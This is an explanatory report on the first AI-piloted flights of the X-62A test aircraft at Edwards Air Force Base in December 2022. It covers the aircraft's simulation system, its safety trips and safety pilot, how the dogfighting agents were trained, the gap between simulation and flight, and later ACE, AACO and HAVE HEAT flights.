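# The First AI-Piloted Flights of the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base, December 2022

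## The aircraft and how an AI agent took control of it

In December 2022, software agents flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 fighter, over Edwards Air Force Base in the California desert. The agents came from two US military research programmes, which took turns using the aircraft. Two people were on board, including a safety pilot who could take back control at any moment.

An agent here is a program that reads the state of the aircraft and its opponent and issues flight commands. Developers produced most of these agents by machine learning. One common method is reinforcement learning. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a safety study for a proposed flight test, describes how the program tries actions in a simulator, over thousands to millions of interactions, and shifts towards the ones that earn a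 reward. Training produces a network of numerical weights instead of written rules, and engineers find this network hard to inspect before a flight.

Air Combat Evolution (ACE) is a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It began in 2019 and uses dogfighting, meaning close combat within visual range, to develop AI that pilots can trust, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO) aims to develop an AI autopilot that can fly, navigate and fight beyond visual range, where an opponent can be detected only through sensors or data links. Edwards AFB's announcement of the flights, *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, names DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Air Force Test Center and the Test Pilot School,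 which owns the X-62A.

### An F-16 that imitates other aircraft

The Test Pilot School trains pilots and engineers to evaluate aircraft, including ones that handle badly. The X-62A can reproduce bad handling, so the school does not need to build a bad aircraft for this training. It is a two-seat F-16D with computers that can make it handle like a transport, a business jet or a design that has not been built. In remarks printed by FLYING, Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, compared it to a research facility's simulator laboratory crammed into a fighter.

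*VISTA*, a briefing by the school and its contractor (Thurling and Landers, 2001), reports that engineers took the airframe off the F-16 production line for modification and that it first flew on 9 April 1992. For most of its life the aircraft was called the NF-16D VISTA, for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft. In October 1998 it flew with the guidance and control code of the X-38, an uncrewed test vehicle, before the X-38 itself flew with that code.

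By the end of the 2010s the equipment was ageing. The Air Force Research Laboratory put about $15 million into modernising it, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI*, which draws on a visit to Edwards days before the AI flights. The Air Force renamed the aircraft X-62A on 14 June 2021, while the work was under way. *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A* (Casem, 2021) explains that the X marks an aircraft for testing radical configurations. The team replaced the old computers, moved to a Linux operating system and installed government-owned simulation software, so that it can add new aircraft for the X-62A to simulate without asking a supplier.

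The aircraft first flew with its new simulation software on 20 September 2022, according to Calspan (2022), which developed the software. That autumn the school checked that the F-16's own controls still worked with the new equipment attached. It then had the X-62A imitate an MQ-20 drone, a Learjet 25 and an F-16.

### From an agent's command to the control surfaces

On an ordinary F-16, a flight control computer turns the pilot's stick movements into commands to the tail and wing surfaces. The X-62A keeps that computer and adds the VISTA Simulation System (VSS), which generates the surface commands when engaged. In the version that Thurling and Landers described in 2001, the simulation computers sent five actuator commands through the F-16's flight control computer. That computer also held the F-16's normal control laws, so the aircraft still worked as an F-16 when the simulation was switched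 off.

Lockheed Martin's Model Following Algorithm works out how the control surfaces must move, using a mathematical model of the aircraft to be imitated. When a command arrives, such as a roll to the left, the algorithm computes how quickly that aircraft would begin to roll and how its nose would move, then drives the real aircraft to match. The simulation that Thurling and Landers demonstrated relied on gains, which are multipliers applied to the pilot's input and to the aircraft's measured response. They noted that model following could cover the whole range of flight conditions, including those where an aircraft's response stops being proportional to the command. They also noted that the F-16's actuators take time to move, which adds a delay to every imitation that software cannot remove.

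The AI flights needed the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation (SACS), which hosts agents from different developers and connects them to the aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) lists the system's components, including a mission computer nicknamed the "Einstein Box" and tablet displays in both cockpits.

The fullest public description of the data path is in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which covers flights in September 2024. On those flights, a human pilot flew and the hosted software only corrected the pilot's commands. SACS passed the aircraft's state to the software, which returned a roll rate and a load factor, the multiple of normal weight acting on the aircraft and crew in a turn. SACS converted the load factor into a pitch rate, and lower layers of the control system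 worked out the deflections of the elevator, ailerons and rudder. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a controller trained by reinforcement learning for a simulated X-62A gave the same two commands plus a throttle setting. If the December 2022 agents used a similar interface, they did roughly what a pilot does with stick and throttle, and left the individual surfaces to conventional software.

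ACE agents also needed a framework called ADOM, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote to link them to the aircraft. The laboratory's technical lead for ACE said in 2024 that the agents could not fly the X-62A without it. The laboratory says its work on the framework also covered simulated weapons, training rules and safety protocols.

The X-62A is itself an F-16, but during the December flights it also simulated one. Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, told Breaking Defense that this was because each F-16 performs slightly differently from the others, and simulating one removes those differences. Engineers had already used the simulated F-16 to check the simulation system, since they could compare it directly with the real aircraft.

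The choice probably also made the agents' task easier. They had trained on a modelled aircraft, and in flight they again commanded a modelled aircraft, whose motion the real one matched as closely as possible. This should narrow the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how an agent behaves in its training simulator and in a real aircraft. Some gap remains because of wind, sensor error and actuator delay.

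### One test, step by step

A sortie is one flight from take-off to landing. A test point is one planned trial within a sortie, with set starting conditions. Each December sortie contained many test points.

Cotting described the sequence to Breaking Defense. The safety pilot brought the aircraft to the right altitude and speed. The person in the front seat loaded the simulated F-16, and the safety pilot engaged it. The X-62A then handled like the simulated F-16, with a human still flying. Next, the person in the front seat used a tablet to load an agent into SACS and select one of several patterns the team had prepared on the ground. Pressing a button in the cockpit gave the agent control.

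In many cases, the agent flew the pattern against a simulated opponent, an aircraft that existed only in software. Computers controlled all the opponents and wingmen in these tests. The system sent the agent the simulated opponent's position during the flight, so the agent did not have to find an enemy with a real sensor. In a later project, HAVE HEAT in 2026, agents on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target, according to the Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades*.

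Hobbs and colleagues describe a plan for a hypothetical test on either the X-62A or a Learjet. At the end of each test point, the test engineer would switch off the agent, and the safety pilot would fly the aircraft until the next one. A control room on the ground would pick the test points and could order a stop.

The safety pilot, who sat in the back, was an F-16 instructor with special training on the X-62A, a qualification that only three people held at the time. The pilot could shut off the agent and the simulation together, which returned the aircraft to flying as a normal F-16. The front seat required a medical examination but no flying qualification. A flight engineer usually sat there to run the simulation, and on the AI flights the person in that seat oversaw the agent. Hobbs and colleagues reverse the two positions in their plan, but the 2001 briefing agrees with Breaking Defense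 that the pilot in command sits in the rear cockpit, which has all the primary aircraft controls.

### The safety trips

Besides the safety pilot, the aircraft was protected by safety trips, automatic cut-offs that work without anyone on board noticing a problem first. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits, and when the aircraft approaches one, it disengages the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Gray, who flew as a safety pilot for ACE, told the publication that the moment is "disconcerting" because things keep looking bad for a second before they slowly improve.

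Hobbs and colleagues list quantities that such a system may monitor: airspeed, roll rate, load factor, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and how far and how fast the control surfaces move. The limits are tighter than the F-16's own, so an agent that reaches them is still within the range where the aircraft can fly safely, and the safety pilot has room to recover.

It is hard to say how much room the agent had to maneuver in 2022. Thurling and Landers gave figures from November 2001, with load factor limits of +6.8 and −2.44 g when the simulation was engaged, and called the permitted region slightly smaller than the basic F-16's. The Air Current reports that the core system of trips, first proven in the late 1990s, was unchanged by the 2022 upgrade, so similar limits are plausible but unconfirmed.

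The engineers deliberately left the trips unchanged. Gray called this "hugely important", given that the school was about to hand the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". They had changed nearly everything around the trips, and redesigning the trips as well would have meant testing new protection and new agents at the same time. The protection also relied on separate systems. Cotting told Breaking Defense that the VSS and SACS are completely independent of the aircraft's flight control system, so when a test breaks one of the set constraints, the VSS disengages and the F-16's normal controls return. A faulty agent could therefore send a bad command without damaging the software that took over afterwards.

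A trip has a price, which is that it interrupts the test. Singletary and colleagues tried a gentler method on the X-62A in 2024, partly to avoid trips. Their software sent the aircraft a blend:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × safe manoeuvre, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the remaining safety margin, with negative values counted as zero, and β sets how sharply the software intervenes. Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies freely. When the aircraft reaches the limit, λ is 1 and the safe manoeuvre takes over. A safety trip instead jumps straight from 0 to 1 and returns control of the aircraft to a human.

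Gray said that every flight test of the agents had been rated "low risk", which at the school meant that the risk of the test point was "no greater than just normally flying an F-16". The rating describes the danger to the crew and the aircraft, and it would be the same for a poor agent as for a good one. It also depended on safeguards besides the VSS trips. In the plan by Hobbs and colleagues, the VSS monitored only the aircraft's own condition, while separate software, backed by the safety pilot, guarded against collisions and against leaving the test area. The December opponents were simulated, so the X-62A could not collide with them. The agents did have to stay within real airspace boundaries, and according to Edwards AFB they did.

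This arrangement made it possible for the team to fly immature software. Engineers normally have to verify flight control software before it flies, and Hobbs and colleagues note that traditional methods may require hundreds of billions of hours of testing for autonomous systems. Machine learning had been off limits in flight-critical systems because of high risk and a lack of independent control, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The X-62A provided that independent control. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said in Prince's *The AI Test Force* that the aircraft can take "very low-maturity software solutions that may perform poorly" without putting itself or the crew at real risk.

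This arrangement also explains how quickly the team could change agents. The 2001 briefing described the simulation computers as not critical to flight safety, and said that a change to their software could be ready to fly in less than an hour. The same reasoning applied to agents. Engineers swapped one programme's agents for the other's in minutes, and an AACO official credited the design of the safety trips with letting the team fly an agent, revise it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Preparing a revision could take longer. Hatch, in *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA*, gives 14 hours as the fastest turnaround for some updated agents by September 2023.

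The agents were never solely responsible for safety. They controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres only during a test point and within limits they could not alter, and either an automatic system or a human could disengage them. This design should prevent accidents even when an agent flies badly, so a safe flight is weak evidence that the agent flew well. Better evidence would be how often the automatic system or the safety pilot had to disengage it. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch in the 2023 dogfights against a crewed F-16. The Air Force's announcement of the December 2022 flights gives no count of disengagements by the automatic system or the safety pilot.

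## The dogfighting flights of DARPA's ACE programme

The agents that ACE flew in December 2022 grew out of a competition held entirely in simulation. Between late 2019 and August 2020, DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams wrote agents to fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one gun fights. The teams ranged from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how their employer, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), built the simulator and the practice opponents.

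Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 in the final. Its agent then met a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course, who flew with a virtual reality headset. The agent won 5–0, mostly with very accurate head-on gun attacks as the two aircraft first met. Banger survived these early passes only in the fifth fight.

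Colonel Dan Javorsek, who then managed ACE, said the AI had consistently beaten the pilot "in this limited environment", according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). One limit was that the simulator gave each agent perfect information about both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues count among the contest's unrealistic features. An agent also scored by pointing its aircraft's nose at the opponent from the right distance, so it didn't have to aim ahead of a moving target as it would when firing bullets. According to Defense News, developers had not yet trained the agents to follow safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from damaging the jet.

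### How a dogfighting agent learns

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, came second in the AlphaDogfight Trials and also beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0. It did not fly in December 2022, but *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes its design and shows how developers can train such an agent by reinforcement learning.

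PHANG-MAN acted 50 times per simulated second. Each time, it received the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and returned stick, rudder and throttle commands. It did damage whenever the opponent was inside a cone, 2 degrees wide, that extended from its nose. The damage depended on the distance d in feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500, for d between 500 and 3,000

The rate was 1 at 500 feet, one half at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it descended below 1,000 feet. The simulator ended the fight as a draw after 300 seconds.

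An untrained agent may never get an opponent into such a narrow cone, so a reward for damage alone could leave it with nothing to learn from. Pope's team therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping. The agent gained points for getting behind its opponent and closing in from there. It lost points when the opponent did the same, and when it flew too low or too close. The penalty for flying low at height h, in feet, was:

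penalty = −4 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 1,300)/20))]

The penalty was about 0.03 points at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and nearly 4 at 1,200 feet, so the agent lost points well before it reached the 1,000-foot floor.

The training algorithm also had to make the agent explore. It maximised the expected total of

reward + α × entropy

where entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is, and α sets how much that variety counts. Without the second term, an agent can settle early on a mediocre tactic and stop trying others.

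The team trained three networks in this way. One manoeuvred to get behind the opponent, and two specialised in shooting, one more aggressively than the other. A fourth network chose among them ten times a second. Training began against easy scripted opponents. Once the agent won more than half its fights, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN. Later, the team matched the agent most often against the opponents it still had trouble beating. The three flying networks each took up to a month to reach their best performance, and the fourth took up to a week.

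APL, whose agents flew in December 2022, used a similar method in 2020 to produce the best of its practice opponents. Each new agent fought stored copies of its predecessors. When it won often enough, APL stored it too and started on the next version.

### Straight to a full-size fighter

DARPA originally planned to move the agents from simulation to small drones and only then to full-size aircraft. In April 2021, Johns Hopkins APL expected dogfights with subscale aircraft later that year, followed by AI flying an L-39 jet trainer against real adversaries in late 2023 and 2024. Javorsek explained in The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* that DARPA was worried about leaving the simulator because earlier efforts had been "brittle" at this step. They were brittle because some agents relied too heavily on "digital artifacts", features of the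 simulation that the real world does not share.

DARPA then skipped the subscale phase. According to DARPA, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE at the time of the flights, credited the X-62A with making this possible and said that going directly to a full-size aircraft saved a year or more. Small drones are attractive mainly because a crash costs little and hurts nobody, but the X-62A's safety trips and safety pilot gave comparable protection on a real fighter.

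A small drone would also have been a poor stand-in for an F-16. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), by an Air Force test pilot, argues that drones differ so much from high-performance aircraft in speed and manoeuvrability that conclusions from drone simulations would probably not carry over. The same objection applies to flying real drones. However, the subscale phase was meant to include live dogfights, and on the X-62A ACE's agents did not face a real aircraft until September 2023.

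### Four developers and one connection

EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL flew agents in December. EpiSci and PhysicsAI had both competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials. In 2021, Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, which won the trials. DARPA named the developers but did not describe their agents, so it is unclear how much of Heron's winning agent Shield AI reused.

All four developers' agents depended on the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM), a Johns Hopkins APL framework that linked them to the X-62A and the simulated fight. It also let the crew and the ground team follow the test. Because the agents shared this framework, each developer didn't have to build its own connection, but a fault in ADOM could have affected every agent. APL says its staff have coordinated all the contributing teams' changes to the agents, test points, control laws and aircraft software for every ACE flight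 test since late 2022.

The ACE agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. The data they received on the opponent may have come to fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors could produce megabits per second. The agents in the air therefore had much the same task as those in the 2020 simulator.

### The December flights and their result

ACE's flights took place over several days in early December. Each sortie lasted about an hour and a half, Hefron told Popular Science's Rob Verger (*Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet*). Every developer's agent controlled the aircraft in dogfighting scenarios, but the team spent part of each sortie checking the aircraft's systems, so no agent flew for a full sortie.

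Robertson, in *US military letting artificial intelligence ‘Hivemind’ fly fighter jet*, reported from a 2023 trade show that Shield AI's agent had flown the F-16 for 82 minutes in December 2022. That is nearly as long as a whole ACE sortie. The figure could be a total across several flights, or it could include time when a human was flying. Robertson does not explain how the time was counted.

In each sortie, the team ran many test points from varied starting conditions, against various simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. The starting conditions matter because an aircraft that begins behind its opponent has a large advantage, so an agent that wins from there may still lose from a neutral or defensive position.

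Hefron reported no major issues and "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. He did not say what the differences were. His description would fit an agent that turned slightly wider than it did in the simulator and still won, or one that lost fights it had won there.

DARPA published no scores against the simulated opponents, no comparison of the four agents, and no figures for how far the flown paths departed from the simulated ones or how long each agent was in control. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of many runs of the same test point in the simulator with many in the air. The team may well have done this, since Hefron could compare flight with simulation, but only his summary is public.

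### Why flight differs from simulation

Small errors can change the result of a dogfight because each command affects the next situation. Pope and colleagues saw this even in simulation, when they moved PHANG-MAN to a different type of graphics processor. Identical inputs then produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million, and these differences, repeated 50 times a second, sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team responded by training with rounded numbers.

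A real aircraft brings much larger errors, and delay is among the easiest to picture. As an illustration, suppose that two aircraft approach each other at a combined 1,200 mph, or about 536 metres per second, and that an agent's command takes effect 0.1 seconds later than it did in training:

536 metres per second × 0.1 seconds ≈ 54 metres

The aircraft are then 54 metres closer than they would have been in the agent's training. The 0.1 seconds is an assumption, not a measurement from the December flights.

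Sideways movement affects aiming more directly. At 3,000 feet, the AlphaDogfight cone was about 32 metres across. An opponent crossing it at 400 mph would move about 18 metres in 0.1 seconds, enough to go from the centre to just outside the cone. An agent can learn to allow for a delay only if its training includes one.

Other errors come from the way engineers run the test. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a small aircraft's controller initially received the time since the start of the engagement as an input. During real flights, the controller ran continuously while a human switched its authority on and off. The elapsed time soon exceeded any value from training, and the controller behaved unpredictably. The X-62A's crew also switched agents on and off in flight, so ACE's developers had reason to look for similar mistakes.

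A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training so that an agent cannot rely on one exact version of it. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes varying racing drones' thrust by 10% and mass by 5% in either direction, and adding random delays of up to 40 milliseconds. Pope and colleagues listed the technique as future work. DARPA has not said how widely ACE's developers used it before December 2022.

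The X-62A itself offered a partial remedy because agents sent it commands just as they did to its simulated model, as Lockheed Martin's Que Harris explains in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

### What pilots noticed

The most specific public example of a problem in flight comes from *Autonomy for the World*, published by the developer Shield AI in June 2025. According to the company, pilots on early test flights found its agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied the closing speed to the distance from the opponent. Engineers built the rule into training, and Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety.

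An agent that earns points for shooting will rush in if nothing in its reward discourages it, and it might do so even in a perfect simulator, so the simulator's physics may not have been wrong here. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages behaviour that the designers did not intend. PHANG-MAN's designers had included a penalty for getting too close, to stop the agent from overshooting its target. In Shield AI's case, pilots supplied a standard that the training had lacked and that a more accurate model of the aircraft would not have provided.

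Shield AI also lists the scores an agent needed before live flight. It had to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it began on the offensive, and die in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the agent used the controls and how accurately it aimed. A fight would stop if separate limits were broken, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

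These marks were conditions for flying, not results achieved in flight. They come from Shield AI's description of its own product and cover all its work on the X-62A. The company does not date the flights on which pilots complained, so those flights may have taken place in December 2022 or in 2023.

### Could the agent recover?

Andrew Metrick, a defence fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes himself as often sceptical of military AI. But he told Popular Science that the flights were "a pretty big step" because putting such software on real hardware is difficult. He wondered whether an agent could recover if the jet did not respond as expected, for instance if it stalled, and thought a human might handle such a case more easily.

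The December flights were poorly suited to answering him. When the aircraft approached a limit, the safety trips disengaged the agent and a human took over. This protected the crew, but it also ended the test just when the agent would have had to recover. The flights could show only whether an agent stayed within its limits and, if it didn't, whether the handover worked.

Because the X-62A can imitate aircraft that handle badly, engineers could in principle use it to study a milder version of Metrick's question. They could make it respond sluggishly while keeping it well within its limits, and see whether the agent adapted. DARPA did not mention such a test in its account of the December flights.

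### What later flights added

ACE flew the X-62A 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023, in three test periods. The War Zone reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. In the last period, two weeks in September 2023, the agents fought an F-16 with a human pilot. They began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The December flights had not tested how the agents handled a human opponent, who can react in ways that no developer scripted, or the risk of colliding with a real aircraft.

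Officials would not say who won. Hefron told Defense News that the purpose was to show that the team could test AI agents safely in air combat. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes remarks made in December 2023 by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. He said that DARPA had briefed him on crewed aircraft fighting uncrewed ones and that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he did not say whether he meant simulated or real fights.

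The Have Remy project mainly studied the move from simulation to flight. In 2025, Lockheed Martin and students of the Test Pilot School trained dozens of agents to evade missiles in simplified, randomised simulators. They moved the best agents through increasingly realistic simulators and flew at least five on the X-62A against simulated missiles, in about half a dozen flights. Participants told Aerospace America that the agents made the transition successfully and mostly flew the expected manoeuvres, but one turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. The participants gave no figures for how closely flight matched simulation.

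All of these flights used the same aircraft, the X-62A. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had controlled an F-16 from the VENOM programme, which converts standard F-16s into test aircraft at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. ACE's contractors designed the conversion kit, which automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, where agents will fight in groups and beyond visual range.

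## The long-range combat flights of the Air Force Research Laboratory

AACO was the second programme to fly agents on the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory set out to develop a broader autopilot than ACE's, one that could fly and navigate, gather intelligence and fight beyond visual range. Combat beyond visual range first appeared on a large scale in the Vietnam War. It gradually became the main form of air combat as weapons and sensors improved, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). An autopilot that could only dogfight would therefore lack the ability to fight at long range, which modern fighters need most.

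### What long-range combat asks of an agent

An agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials won by keeping its nose on the opponent, but at long range an agent has to make a series of decisions, some of which it cannot reverse. According to *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), an aircraft must save energy, reach a good position, judge whether a radar track is reliable enough to act on, and choose when to use one of its few missiles. After firing, it must support the missile and evade anything the opponent has launched. Support usually means tracking the target and sending the missile updates until its own seeker takes over, so an aircraft that turns away too early may waste the shot.

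The results of these decisions are delayed. In one of Sun and Tan's simulated shots, a missile launched from about 16 nautical miles took 28 or 36 seconds to hit, depending on how it steered. Their agent makes a decision every 0.4 seconds, so it would make 70 to 90 more decisions before the missile hit.

This delay makes training harder. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually count a later reward for less, by multiplying it by a number γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay:

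value now = γⁿ × reward received n steps later

With γ = 0.99, a hit 70 steps away keeps about half its value. If the agent acted 50 times a second, as PHANG-MAN did, the same 28 seconds would contain 1,400 steps, and the hit would keep less than a millionth. Designers can compensate by raising γ, but that tends to make learning noisier. Having the agent make decisions less often is simpler and suits long-range combat. Sun and Tan's agent decides only whether to fire and how to change heading, altitude and speed, while a conventional controller moves the control surfaces. The Air Force Research Laboratory has not said whether AACO's agents worked this way.

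Aircraft also manoeuvre less violently at long range, until one has to dodge a missile, so small errors in the simulated aircraft matter less. The 54-metre error in the earlier delayed-command example is about 6% of the distance between two aircraft 3,000 feet apart, but only 0.15% if they are 20 nautical miles apart.

The sensors are harder to simulate well. Search notes that radar warning receivers can report threats that do not exist, and that infrared cameras can lose a target when it stands out poorly against the sky. Radar can also get distances wrong. It measures distance by timing an echo, and if the echo returns after the next pulse has left, the radar may match it to the wrong pulse. The greatest distance it can measure without this confusion is:

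speed of light / (2 × pulses per second)

A radar sending 10,000 pulses per second can measure distance unambiguously only up to 15 km, so an aircraft 40 km away could appear to be 10 km away. Radars can resolve this ambiguity by varying the pulse rate, but an agent in real combat would still have to act on tracks that are sometimes late, wrong or missing.

### What the agents did in December

Terry Wilson, who managed AACO, told Breaking Defense that its flights, roughly six by 16 December, focused on basic aviation and navigation tasks. They also included some simulated one-on-one fights against a virtual enemy beyond visual range. Wilson did not mention intelligence-gathering, so the flights seem to have covered only part of the programme's goal.

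The basic tasks were not new for a machine, since the Sperry Corporation built the first aircraft autopilot in 1912. They were probably useful for checking the connection between the agent and the aircraft. Engineers can see at once if a neural network misses an assigned heading or altitude. In a fight, several moves may be reasonable, so it is harder to tell a fault from a poor tactic.

The agents also stayed within real airspace boundaries during the engagements. This is harder in long-range combat because it needs so much room. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 1,200 mph close 20 miles every minute. An agent trying to outrun a missile may reach the edge of the test range, so a tactic that works in a simulator without boundaries can be unusable in the air. The laboratory did not describe how the boundaries affected the agents' choices.

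AACO's agents, like ACE's, received the opponent's position from software. James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's former commandant, now manages DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR). He told Aerospace America in July 2026 that the agents in DARPA's earlier X-62A flights had "perfect" information. He also said that all earlier DARPA and Air Force work on AI for combat had used some kind of simulation in place of what a human pilot experiences.

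The Air Force Research Laboratory did not say whether AACO's software added simulated radar errors to the opponent's position. If it added none, the agents did not have to judge whether a track was reliable enough to act on. In either case, the aircraft's motion was real but its sensors were simulated, and long-range combat depends less on motion and more on sensors than a dogfight does.

Fighting a single opponent was a simplification too. DARPA's *AIR*, the programme's official page, lists fully integrated sensors and larger engagements among the "previously avoided" problems that AIR is meant to solve. Valpiani plans to start AIR's agents on dogfights, then move them to one-on-one fights at growing distances, then two against two, and finally four against four. He said a new human pilot may need one to two years to become proficient at four-against-four fights.

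### What the laboratory left out

The Air Force published less about AACO than about ACE. DARPA named ACE's four developers, while the Air Force Research Laboratory credited AACO's agents only to its AACO team and named no companies or individuals.

It also published no outcomes and did not say how many engagements the agents flew, how far away the opponent started or whether the opponent could shoot back. An AACO official said that flying the agents was critical to "validate the difference from the simulator to live flights", but gave no figure for that difference.

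The training method is known only in outline, from a later flight. King reports in *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing* that the AACO agents flown in August 2023 were neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning. He does not describe their rewards, the data they received or the commands they gave. The public record supports the claim that AACO's agents could fly the aircraft through simulated long-range fights, but gives no basis for judging how well they fought.

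### Two programmes on one aircraft

The joint campaign showed most clearly how quickly different AI systems could be tested on the same aircraft. On 9 December, the X-62A flew with one AI system and took off again less than two hours later with a completely different one, according to Breaking Defense. Engineers needed only minutes to switch the software, so in several cases pilots completed tests for ACE and AACO within hours of each other.

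Cotting, the school's research director, said that he could fly the aircraft twice a day and that it served as its own ground simulator. Engineers could therefore change the software, test it on the parked jet, and fly AACO's revised agents within hours.

A quick return to the air is valuable because flights cannot provide enough practice to train an agent. Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says in TWZ's *Future Of Artificial Intelligence Dominated Air Combat Showcased* that training takes millions of runs and that an hour in an F-16 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Major Ross Elder, another test pilot, adds that an agent may train millions of times in a day on something the team has seen "once or twice in reality".

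Engineers can use each flight to find where the simulator is wrong. They correct it, retrain the agent and fly again to see whether the correction helped. The faster they repeat this, the fewer simulated hours the agent spends learning to exploit the simulator's errors.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Aircraft Experiment (AAx)* page predicts that the X-62A will allow a tenfold increase in real-world test events. The December flights showed that the team could change agents quickly, but the laboratory gave no example of an AACO agent that performed better after a revision.

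### From the X-62A to an uncrewed jet

On 25 July 2023, AACO's agents flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed 30-foot jet that Kratos built to accompany crewed fighters. The three-hour flight took place over the test ranges off Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where a crewed F-15E flew in formation with the Valkyrie.

The agents had matured over millions of hours of simulation and ten sorties on the X-62A, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023). The team also ran ground tests and hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect an aircraft's real equipment to a simulated flight. One million hours is about 114 years, while the ten sorties would total about 15 hours if AACO's were as long as ACE's, which lasted about an hour and a half. AACO had flown roughly six sorties by mid-December, so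 about four of the ten probably came later.

The Valkyrie had no cockpit and so no safety pilot. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said the July flight had proved a "multi-layer safety framework" for such an aircraft. Elder had explained earlier that a ground station would control the Valkyrie first and then hand it over to the AI, so the agents may have been in control for less than the full three hours of the sortie.

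Hamilton also said that an agent had solved a "tactically relevant" challenge problem. DefenseScoop's *Air Force flight tests AI agents with Valkyrie drone* notes that the Air Force did not say what the problem was. King describes the July flight more modestly, as a demonstration of standard aviation tasks, navigation and safety guardrails. The 22 August flight more clearly involved combat, as AACO's agents flew the Valkyrie against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and mission systems. AACO had followed the same order on the X-62A, starting with basic flying and then fighting simulated opponents.

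The drone flights suggest that AACO's work was not limited to one aircraft, since the X-62A had been imitating an F-16 in December. Sun and Tan tested a similar transfer in simulation by training an agent only on an F-16 and then having it fly four other fighters without retraining. It won 45.5% of its fights on average once the flight controllers had been adapted to each aircraft. An agent that gives only general commands can let the controller handle many of the differences between aircraft. The laboratory has not said how much retraining AACO's agents needed for the Valkyrie.

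### A real sensor in 2026

Unlike in AACO's December flights, an agent flying the X-62A in the later HAVE HEAT tests used a real infrared sensor to intercept a real aircraft, a T-38 jet trainer. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The agent came from Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, which ran the tests with the Test Pilot School. The tests ended in April 2026.

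The sensor sat in a pod under the aircraft and detected the T-38's heat. It sends out no signal, so it does not warn the target and radio jamming does not affect it. However, it has no echo to time, so it cannot measure distance the way a radar does. Lockheed Martin has not explained how the agent judged its distance from the T-38.

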